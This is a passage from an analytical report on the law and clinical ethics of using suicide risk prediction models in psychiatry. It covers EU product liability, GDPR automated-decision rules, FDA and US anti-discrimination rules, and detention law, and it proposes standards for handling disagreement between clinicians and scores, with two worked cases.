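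| What went wrong | Where the family can seek compensation |
|---|---|
| The software was defective | European product liability law, with some help proving the case |
| The hospital failed to test the software or train staff | National negligence law |
| The clinician ignored signs of danger | National malpractice law |

A hospital that breaches its oversight duties under the AI Act can still owe a patient's family no compensation if the family cannot prove under national law that the breach led to the death. Madeira and colleagues point out that a service can also use a fully compliant tool negligently.

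### When a missed suicide counts as a product defect

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product and its maker can be liable without having been careless. Compensation covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A patient who developed a diagnosable disorder after a wrongful detention could therefore have a claim if defective software caused it.

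The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, a family there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

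Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A hospital that installed a suicide model in 2024 may therefore be subject to different rules from one that buys the same model in 2027. However, Jones Day expects a substantial modification or update to bring some older products under the new directive.

A low score before a suicide does not prove that the software is defective. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its instructions, its foreseeable use and, if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to fulfil that purpose. If a company discloses that its model, like the pooled cohort models, misses more than half of suicides, buyers should expect it to miss some. The family in the example has a stronger case because the company knew that the model was unreliable for new patients and sold it for triage without a warning.

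The family must still prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- **Disclosure.** A family with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
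- **Causation.** Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, as long as the family shows that what it alleges is likely.

The company can rebut every presumption. Suicide is a typical harm from a tool that understates suicide risk, but the company could still show that a correct score would probably have led only to a routine phone call with little effect. That defence would be weaker in the example, because staff could have kept the man in hospital that night. The AI Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, and until they apply, a family can't rely on a breach of them to establish a defect, though a breach of the medical-device rules may be enough.

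The directive works against the liability sink because the company cannot reduce what it owes the family on the grounds that a third party, such as the clinician, also made a mistake. The company also cannot limit its liability to the family by contract, though it may later recover part of the money from the hospital if national law allows. But a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault, and companies may try to use that rule after a suicide. That would be a harsh argument from the maker of a product meant to prevent suicide, and national courts will have to decide whether to accept it.

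Hospitals can also become manufacturers, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or who substantially modifies one and puts it back into service. Modification could be a problem for hospitals that follow Walsh and colleagues' advice to recalibrate a model on local patients. Under the directive's general definition, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. A hospital can reduce its exposure by asking the developer to include local recalibration in that assessment. A public hospital might also argue that it has not put the software into service, because the definition requires a commercial activity, but the wording is open to dispute.

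### Scores that other people follow

European data-protection law gives patients some rights without proof of injury. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that the law authorises, all with safeguards. The conditions are stricter when a decision uses health data.

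This rule may affect hospitals even if a clinician always makes the final decision, because the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise she would have no effective protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

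The case was about credit, but a hospital could face the same argument. If triage staff send nearly everyone with a low score home, a patient could argue that the software made the decision and staff only signed it off. The argument is weaker for an alert that only prompts a conversation, because a few extra questions hardly have a "similarly significant" effect. If clinicians rarely depart from a score even when their own assessment contradicts it, the hospital will find it hard to show that they are deciding for themselves.

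Given Dawes, Faust and Meehl's evidence, a hospital that wanted accurate predictions might discourage clinicians from overriding a score. But the SCHUFA ruling gives the hospital a reason to want clinicians who really can reject one. It can satisfy both aims if the prediction rule supplies only the probability and the treatment does not follow automatically from it.

Italy has gone further in reserving decisions for people. Law 132/2025, passed in September, treats medical AI as support and leaves decisions on prevention, diagnosis and treatment to doctors. Patients have a right to know when a service uses AI in their care, and services may not use it to restrict access on discriminatory grounds. The law also requires periodic checks and updates of AI systems to reduce errors.

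This protects patients from decisions that no person has considered, but it does little to help psychiatrists who are already anxious about the law. Madeira and colleagues warn that the new law may leave clinicians with extensive responsibility unless they have some recourse against developers of defective tools and against services that use tools negligently.

### How the United States regulates risk scores

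The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its courts have been reluctant to treat healthcare software as a product because software is intangible and opaque, which makes it hard to fit into traditional product law. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, found only 51 cases to analyse about physical injuries from AI or other software. They included cases about software that doctors used to make decisions, systems for managing care, and software inside medical devices. Courts may be becoming less reluctant. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product-liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide, though the ruling came before any trial.

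The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
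4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly and said that software would normally count as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific medical condition or supported a time-critical decision. The January 2026 revision is more lenient. Where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA no longer plans to enforce the device rules against software that gives only that recommendation, if it meets the other conditions. The revision also softens the position on risk scores, but software for urgent decisions is still less likely to be exempt, because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the reasons for an output.

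A 90-day suicide score for outpatients is therefore less likely to be regulated as a device than it was in 2022, provided that psychiatrists can understand how the model produced it. That may be difficult if the model has hundreds of predictors. A score designed for deciding whether the man in Case B goes home tonight is more likely to be a device. FDA guidance is not binding, so whether a particular product is a device depends on the statute and on what the maker intends the software to do.

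The fourth condition also reinforces the liability sink. Software can avoid FDA review because a clinician is supposed to check its reasoning, and if she does not, the family can sue her. Lawton and colleagues note that presenting a system as support for clinicians makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market. When the FDA has not examined a model, the hospital has even more reason to test it before telling staff to use it.

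### Checking a tool for the people it scores

A 2024 rule on discrimination in health care also applies to US hospitals that receive federal money. They may not use decision-support tools, from simple checklists to AI, in ways that discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use variables that measure these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Most suicide models use age and sex, and many use psychiatric diagnoses, which can measure disability. The rule does not ban such variables, but it makes hospitals as well as developers responsible for asking what effect they have.

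Hospitals had to comply with this part of the rule by May 2025. That October, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left in place the duty to examine tools for discrimination on other grounds. Enforcement is less certain because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intentional discrimination. A biased risk model would usually discriminate through unequal effects.

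Some states restrict what AI may do in therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment plans or recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. If a suicide score prompts a therapist to ask questions, she still makes the decision. But software that infers suicidal intent from a client's voice might count as detecting a mental state, even if she reviews the result. Nevada passed a related law in 2025. Like the Italian law, these laws ensure that a professional is responsible without making her tools more accurate.

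The clearest ruling on an institution's own duty to check its tools comes from a Canadian prison case. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools, including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess prisoners' psychopathy and risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The results could affect his security classification and chances of parole.

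In Ewert v Canada (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled partly in Ewert's favour. A statute required the Correctional Service of Canada to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The majority held that this duty covered test results, and that the service had broken it by continuing to use assessment tools despite knowing for years of concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous people. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased. The court rejected his constitutional claims and did not order the service to stop using the tools. It expected the service to investigate, and to change or abandon a tool if the research showed a problem.

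The ruling depends on a statute about prisons, so it does not bind hospitals, even in Canada. But its reasoning also fits a hospital that buys a risk model. A psychiatrist with one patient can't tell whether a suicide model works for Black women, just as a psychologist who scores one prisoner can't tell whether the tool works for Indigenous people in general. Only an organisation with records of many patients can investigate whether the model works for a particular group.

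Even a large organisation may have too little data on some groups of patients, as Bentley and colleagues' study showed for Black patients, and a single hospital could need decades to collect enough for a reliable test. The hospital could reasonably start by asking the developer for results by group, pooling its data with other hospitals', and telling clinicians which groups the developer has not adequately tested.

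## Standards proposed for handling a disagreement

A clinician still has to decide what to do when a risk model's score conflicts with her own judgement, however well the hospital has tested the model. Psychiatrists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed standards for making that decision, and professional bodies have said who is responsible for it.

### Justified integration

Madeira and colleagues propose a standard of care they call justified integration. A psychiatrist who follows it neither accepts nor rejects a score automatically. She works out whether the score is relevant to her patient, and has a reason for following or overriding it. The standard has eight requirements:

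| Requirement | What it means for a risk score | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Staff know what the model predicts and what it was not designed for | Developer and deployer |
| Model limits | Users know how accurate it is, for whom it works less well, and when its data are a poor match | Developer and deployer |
| Local validation | The service checks the model on its own patients before routine use | Deployer |
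| Patient fit | The psychiatrist considers whether the patient resembles those in the development data | Clinician |
| Clinical coherence | She checks the score against the history, her examination and what relatives report | Clinician |
| Consent and transparency | Patients learn about the AI when it matters to their consent or trust | Deployer and clinician |
| High-stakes documentation | She records why she followed or overrode the score in decisions such as admission, discharge or detention | Clinician |
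| Audit and feedback | The service monitors accuracy, bias, alert fatigue, coercion and complaints | Deployer |

Clinicians are solely responsible for only three of the eight standards, but they depend on other people's work to meet them. The psychiatrist in Case A can't judge whether the woman resembles the patients in the development data if the developer has not described those patients.

Many guidelines require only a "human in the loop". The American Medical Association, for example, wants someone "capable of intervening or overriding the output of an AI model". Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote this wording and object that such rules don't specify when to override. A clinician who accepts every score without reading it could still count as a human in the loop. Madeira and colleagues instead want a "human-in-reasoning",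 someone who understands the score's purpose and limits, checks it against the patient's case, and records her reasons whether she follows or overrides it.

Justified integration is only a proposal. Madeira and colleagues base it on European law and call for research on how it would affect coercion, patients' trust and clinicians' workload. For England, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* also favours judging how a decision was made. It argues that better statistical performance alone cannot oblige doctors to use a tool, and that any such obligation should depend on the hospital's endorsement and on minimum standards of transparency.

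The coherence requirement could defeat the purpose of the score. A score is most useful when it reveals a danger the clinician has not noticed, and such a score will not fit her picture of the patient. If she treats the mismatch as a reason to override, she will repeat the mistake that Meehl's followers warned about. The requirement makes more sense as an instruction to look for an explanation for the mismatch.

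### Whether to lower one's confidence

A standard problem in philosophy is how two equally competent people should respond when they examine the same evidence and disagree. On one common view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident. Grote and Berens, in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), apply the problem to a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently with similar confidence. If the dermatologist thinks cancer is 80% likely and an equally reliable algorithm gives 20%, weighting them equally would give a probability near 50%.

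According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens thought "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they also saw that it is hard to decide how much weight to give an algorithm without knowing how it reaches its results, and argued that this uncertainty could undermine doctors' authority as experts. Machine Learning for Science (2021) adds that doctors might then decide defensively when a diagnosis is uncertain, and beginners might find it harder to become experts.

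The equal-weight view is hard to apply in psychiatry because the psychiatrist and the model usually have different evidence, and averaging estimates based on different evidence can give the wrong answer. In the illustrative emergency department, patients the model flagged had a 20% risk, and patients clinicians rated high had a 4.8% risk. Patients who were in both groups had a 34% risk, which is higher than any average of the two figures. The psychiatrist in Case A should therefore look for information in the model's data that she has not considered, and for anything she knows that is missing from the data.

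### Calling in another clinician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement", under which another physician must give a second opinion if an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's. No further step is needed if the AI agrees with the physician.

Kempt and Nagel argue that doctors settle disagreements by exchanging reasons. A doctor can change a colleague's mind by challenging his reasoning, but no argument will change a model's output. The doctor is left with a result that she can neither confirm nor refute, and has to justify rejecting it. They compare this to getting a second opinion from a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees, then dies before explaining why. They think the doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer share responsibility for it.

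Human experts can't always explain their judgements either. Someone who recognises a lesion at a glance, for example, may be unable to say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* accepts this but argues that relying on a colleague still differs from relying on a model, partly because others can question a colleague and hold him to account.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so a doctor would also have to justify a decision when the AI agrees with her. The illustrative emergency department supports their argument. The clinician and the model both rated 83 of the 240 patients who would attempt suicide as low risk, and under the rule of disagreement nobody would look at those patients again.

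Pozzi and colleagues add that a second opinion takes time, and that the second doctor may introduce a third view or share the first doctor's biases. The number of disagreements is also a problem. In the same illustration, the clinician and the model disagree about 1,926 of 10,000 patients, so nearly one in five would need a second clinician.

A second clinician's rating adds little information. Patients whom the model flagged but the first clinician rated low-risk had a 17% risk. If a second clinician of the same accuracy independently rated them low-risk as well, the risk would fall only to 14%. A colleague can help more by asking new questions or phoning a relative.

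Pozzi and colleagues also question whether every disagreement must be settled in favour of one side. In their example, an AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient with a small clot in the lung, while the doctor, worried about bleeding, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The recommendation might lead the doctor to choose a shorter course of the drug. In Case A there are several options between a routine appointment and admission, so the psychiatrist can respond to the score without accepting that the woman is in immediate danger.

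### What professional bodies say

US professional guidance puts responsibility mainly on the clinician. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) as policy. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), reports that physicians "are accountable for their application of AI and outcomes of its use" and should use it only to supplement their own decisions. According to Law360, this applies even when the hospital supplies the AI. Madeira and colleagues, however, would hold the hospital responsible for tools it chose and never tested.

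The FSMB has since set up a workgroup to draft further recommendations, particularly on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB (2026)).

In 2023, the American Psychiatric Association's newspaper told members that physicians "remain responsible for the care they provide" and can be liable if they rely on AI and a patient comes to harm (Psychiatric News, *AI in Psychiatry*). It said they should review any AI output carefully before using it in a treatment plan, and be open with patients about how they use AI. The association approved its *Position Statement on the Role of Augmented Intelligence in Clinical Practice* in March 2024. Most members may not have risk scores in mind when they think of AI. In the association's 2026 survey, *AI in Psychiatric Practice*, 40% of psychiatrists had not used AI in their practice, and those who had used it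 did so mostly for workflow tasks such as writing notes.

The American Psychological Association issued ethical guidance for psychologists in June 2025. Currier (2025), in *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology*, quotes its opening, which mentions tools that assist with clinical decisions. Videra Health, a software vendor, summarises the guidance as requiring psychologists to tell patients when and how AI is involved in their care, evaluate its output critically, and oversee its recommendations.

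NHS England has banned the use of risk predictions to allocate care, and the Royal College of Psychiatrists has welcomed the ban. It affects the two cases more directly than general advice about AI does.

Holding the clinician responsible gives her a reason to be careful but no guidance on whether to follow a score. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* argues that this principle becomes ethically strained when clinicians cannot realistically question an algorithm's output.

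### More assessment, but not less care

Several of these proposals point towards a rule that a score may prompt further assessment but may not by itself reduce a patient's care or justify detention. Madeira and colleagues say scores should not become "warrants for restriction", and Fazel and colleagues oppose using them to withdraw treatment. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's *Policy Statement on the Role of AI* calls for regulation to ensure that automated systems do not reduce or withhold needed care or override clinical judgement.

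The rule makes statistical sense because a high score from a typical suicide model is much more informative than a low one. In the illustrative emergency department, where the average risk is 2.4%, a high score raises a patient's estimated risk to 20%, while a low score reduces it only to 1.3%. If a clinician's interview suggested a 10% risk, a low score would reduce the estimate only to about 5.5%, even if the score were independent evidence, and the patient would still need a full assessment.

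Mistakes caused by a low score are also harder to detect. A clinician can find out by talking to the patient that a high score led to an unnecessary assessment, but if she sends someone home because of a low score, the mistake may go unnoticed until he is injured or dead.

The rule requires extra staff time. If each flagged patient needs a half-hour assessment, the 608 flags in the emergency department take 304 hours, or about two and a half hours for each patient who would attempt suicide, compared with 42 hours in the outpatient clinics. The service cannot recover that time by using low scores to shorten other assessments. If staffing is fixed, the extra work may make other patients wait longer, so a service can follow the rule for each patient and reduce care overall. A service should therefore set its threshold according to the staff it has.

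A low score might also help a patient who wants to leave hospital. The asymmetric rule allows this if the score is one piece of evidence among several, but forbids a discharge based on the score alone.

### What the law requires before detention

Detention law generally requires evidence about the individual that a score cannot supply. In Winterwerp v the Netherlands (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that, except in emergencies, a state needs objective medical evidence of a true mental disorder before it can detain someone. The disorder must also be serious enough to warrant confinement.

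In England, detention for assessment under the Mental Health Act 1983 ordinarily requires recommendations from two doctors who have personally examined the patient. In 2021, the High Court ruled that a video examination does not meet this requirement. The doctors must find a mental disorder that warrants detention in hospital, and conclude that detention is needed for the patient's health or safety or to protect others. A doctor who has seen only an algorithm's score cannot lawfully make this recommendation.

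In the United States, Addington v Texas (1979) requires states to prove the grounds for long-term commitment by "clear and convincing" evidence. Texas generally also requires evidence of a recent overt act, or a continuing pattern of behaviour, that tends to confirm the danger. Emergency holds require less evidence. California, for example, allows a hold of up to 72 hours on probable cause.

"Clear and convincing" describes how firmly the evidence must establish the legal grounds, and does not set a minimum probability of suicide. A hospital could prove beyond doubt that a model estimated a patient's suicide risk at 20% and still fail to prove that he met the legal test.

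Staff could still meet the "not by itself" standard too easily by adding a vague worry to a high score. A stricter test is whether the other evidence would justify detention without the score. A supporter of statistical prediction can object that this discards useful information, since in the illustration a high score raises the risk from 4.8% to 34% for patients whom clinicians also rate high. But about two-thirds of those patients would not attempt suicide. It is reasonable to insist that staff find separate evidence in the assessment prompted by the score before they take away someone's liberty.

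### Should emergency departments have to use scores?

Hospital accreditors in the United States could make scores compulsory. Participants in the 2026 National Psychiatry Resident Debate competition debated whether accreditors should require AI for sorting emergency patients by suicide risk, and some of them, along with a judge, set out both sides in Psychiatric Times.

Supporters of requiring AI argue that clinicians miss chances to prevent suicide. About 48,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2024, and nearly half of people who die by suicide see a health professional in the month before. Supporters cite Bentley and colleagues' finding that models ranked emergency patients better than clinicians did. They argue that accreditors already require validated suicide screening, so AI would only help clinicians carry out an existing duty better. They also say clinicians exaggerate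 how much of a patient's record they have read, whereas software would review all of it. They expect a mandate to push hospitals to replace outdated record systems and regularly check models for bias.

Opponents say the research is too weak to justify a mandate. They cite a 2025 review of 23 earlier reviews, which rated only 4% as highly rigorous. If 1% of patients had the predicted outcome, only 8.3% of those flagged by a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have it. In an emergency department, a false alarm could lead to an involuntary hold. Opponents also say that up to 21% of records contain errors, and that a wrong entry could permanently mark a patient as high risk. Some patients in crisis may not be able to consent to the use of AI. Opponents want randomised trials in emergency departments first, and ask why accreditors should require AI when they do not require treatments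 with better evidence.

Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Bentley and colleagues' models depended on clinicians' assessments, so a hospital could not match the models' accuracy by installing software and shortening the interview. Hallucination is a problem of systems that generate text. A model that calculates a probability from coded fields does not invent facts in that way, so opponents' claim that AI "hallucinates" up to 94% of the time does not apply to it. A low PPV is a weak reason not to ask people more questions.

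Opponents of a mandate currently have the better argument. Neither REACH VET nor Vanderbilt's trial of alerts tested emergency decisions or showed that a score prevents deaths. An accreditor could instead require hospitals that choose to use a score to validate it locally and to forbid staff from discharging or detaining anyone because of the score alone. That would address opponents' fear of coercion without forcing every hospital to buy a model.

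### Case A: a high score and a reassuring patient

The psychiatrist rated the woman's risk as low before opening the model's score. The clinic has validated the model on its own outpatients, and the woman has a long record, so the psychiatrist has no obvious reason to dismiss the score. The psychiatrist asks about the events behind it.

Suppose the woman explains that both emergency visits followed panic attacks, and that she has slept about three hours a night since her medication changed. She still denies suicidal thoughts, even on her worst nights. The psychiatrist now has a new problem to treat, but no grounds for detention. She reviews the medication, writes a safety plan with the woman, and brings the next appointment forward. Her note might read:

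> I rated her risk low before opening the score, which put her in the top 1% of clinic patients for risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days. I asked about both emergency visits, which were for panic attacks, and about the new medication. She has been sleeping three hours a night since it started. She denies suicidal thoughts or plans, now or on her worst nights. I still rate her immediate risk low, but the poor sleep is new and my rating covers only this week. There are no grounds for admission. Her medication has been changed. We wrote a safety plan together, and she has a copy. She will have a phone call in three days and an appointment in seven days instead of six weeks. I will reassess her sooner if she misses the call, sleeps no better or has any suicidal thoughts. I explained the alert to her.

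The psychiatrist has overridden the score on whether to admit the woman, but has acted on it by asking more questions and seeing her sooner. Kempt and Nagel's rule would also require a second psychiatrist's opinion. The first psychiatrist could discuss the case with a colleague that week, since the plan doesn't need to wait for a second opinion.

If the woman had said she was storing tablets for an overdose, the psychiatrist would have had to consider admission. Her answer would then have been the main evidence, and the score would have mattered mostly because it led to the question.

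### Case B: a low score and a worrying patient

The low score fails the patient-fit requirement because the hospital has almost no record of the man. The clinician should set the score aside and continue the assessment. She asks staff to stay with him, checks whether he has been drinking, and speaks to his brother separately.

Suppose the brother says that the man lost his job on Monday and has been giving away his belongings. An hour later, the man tells the clinician that he decided last week to kill himself. He agrees to come into hospital. Her note might read:

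> 23:40. The model score is low, but we have almost no previous records for the patient here, so I did not rely on it. He gives short, flat answers and cannot say what he will do tomorrow. He is not intoxicated. His brother reports that the patient lost his job on Monday and has been giving away belongings. 00:50. The patient says he decided last week to end his life and still intends to. His immediate risk is high. I discussed this by phone with the on-call psychiatrist, who agrees. The patient accepts voluntary admission. A staff member will stay with him until he reaches the ward.

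If he had refused admission, the clinician could have asked for an assessment for detention, citing his stated intention, his brother's account and his refusal. His low score would not have prevented her from doing so.

The case would be harder if the man said nothing more and asked to leave. The clinician would then have only the man's manner, his vague answer and his brother's worry to go on. These would justify urging him to stay and urgently calling a senior colleague, but they might not justify detaining him. A full assessment and a reasoned note would not guarantee the right decision.

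### Little time and defensive notes

A clinician may have only ten minutes to make a decision, though these standards assume she can consider it carefully. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes a study in which expert pathologists, working under severe time pressure, sometimes abandoned correct assessments for an AI's wrong ones. A hospital therefore needs to decide in advance, for example, who can give a second opinion at night and what staff should do if nobody is available. A sensible default is the option that is easiest to reverse, such as asking the patient to wait, as long as waiting does not become detention without legal authority.

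English law requires a second doctor for most detentions, but a single clinician can send a patient home. If a hospital can provide second opinions for only some disagreements, it could start with patients whom a clinician wants to discharge despite a high score and a specific warning sign. That group would be much smaller than the one in five patients covered by Kempt and Nagel's rule.

Notes also take time. At Kaiser's lowest alert threshold, with 162 flagged visits a day, a three-minute note for each would take about eight hours of staff time. At the threshold that flags the top 1%, the notes would take 42 minutes a day. Madeira and colleagues suggest short templates, checks on a sample of notes, clear responsibility for each alert, and protected time for reviewing high-stakes cases.

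Clinicians who fear lawsuits may write notes to protect themselves. If a hospital requires a reason only for overriding a score, following the score becomes easier, even when the score is wrong. Madeira and colleagues avoid this by requiring a reason for either choice. But clinicians using a template can still write empty sentences such as "score noted, clinical judgement applied". In a useful note, the clinician gives at least one fact about the patient that bears on the decision and states what would change the plan.

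Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* that a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could fit her own to it. She can make this harder by taking a few seconds to record an estimate before opening the score.
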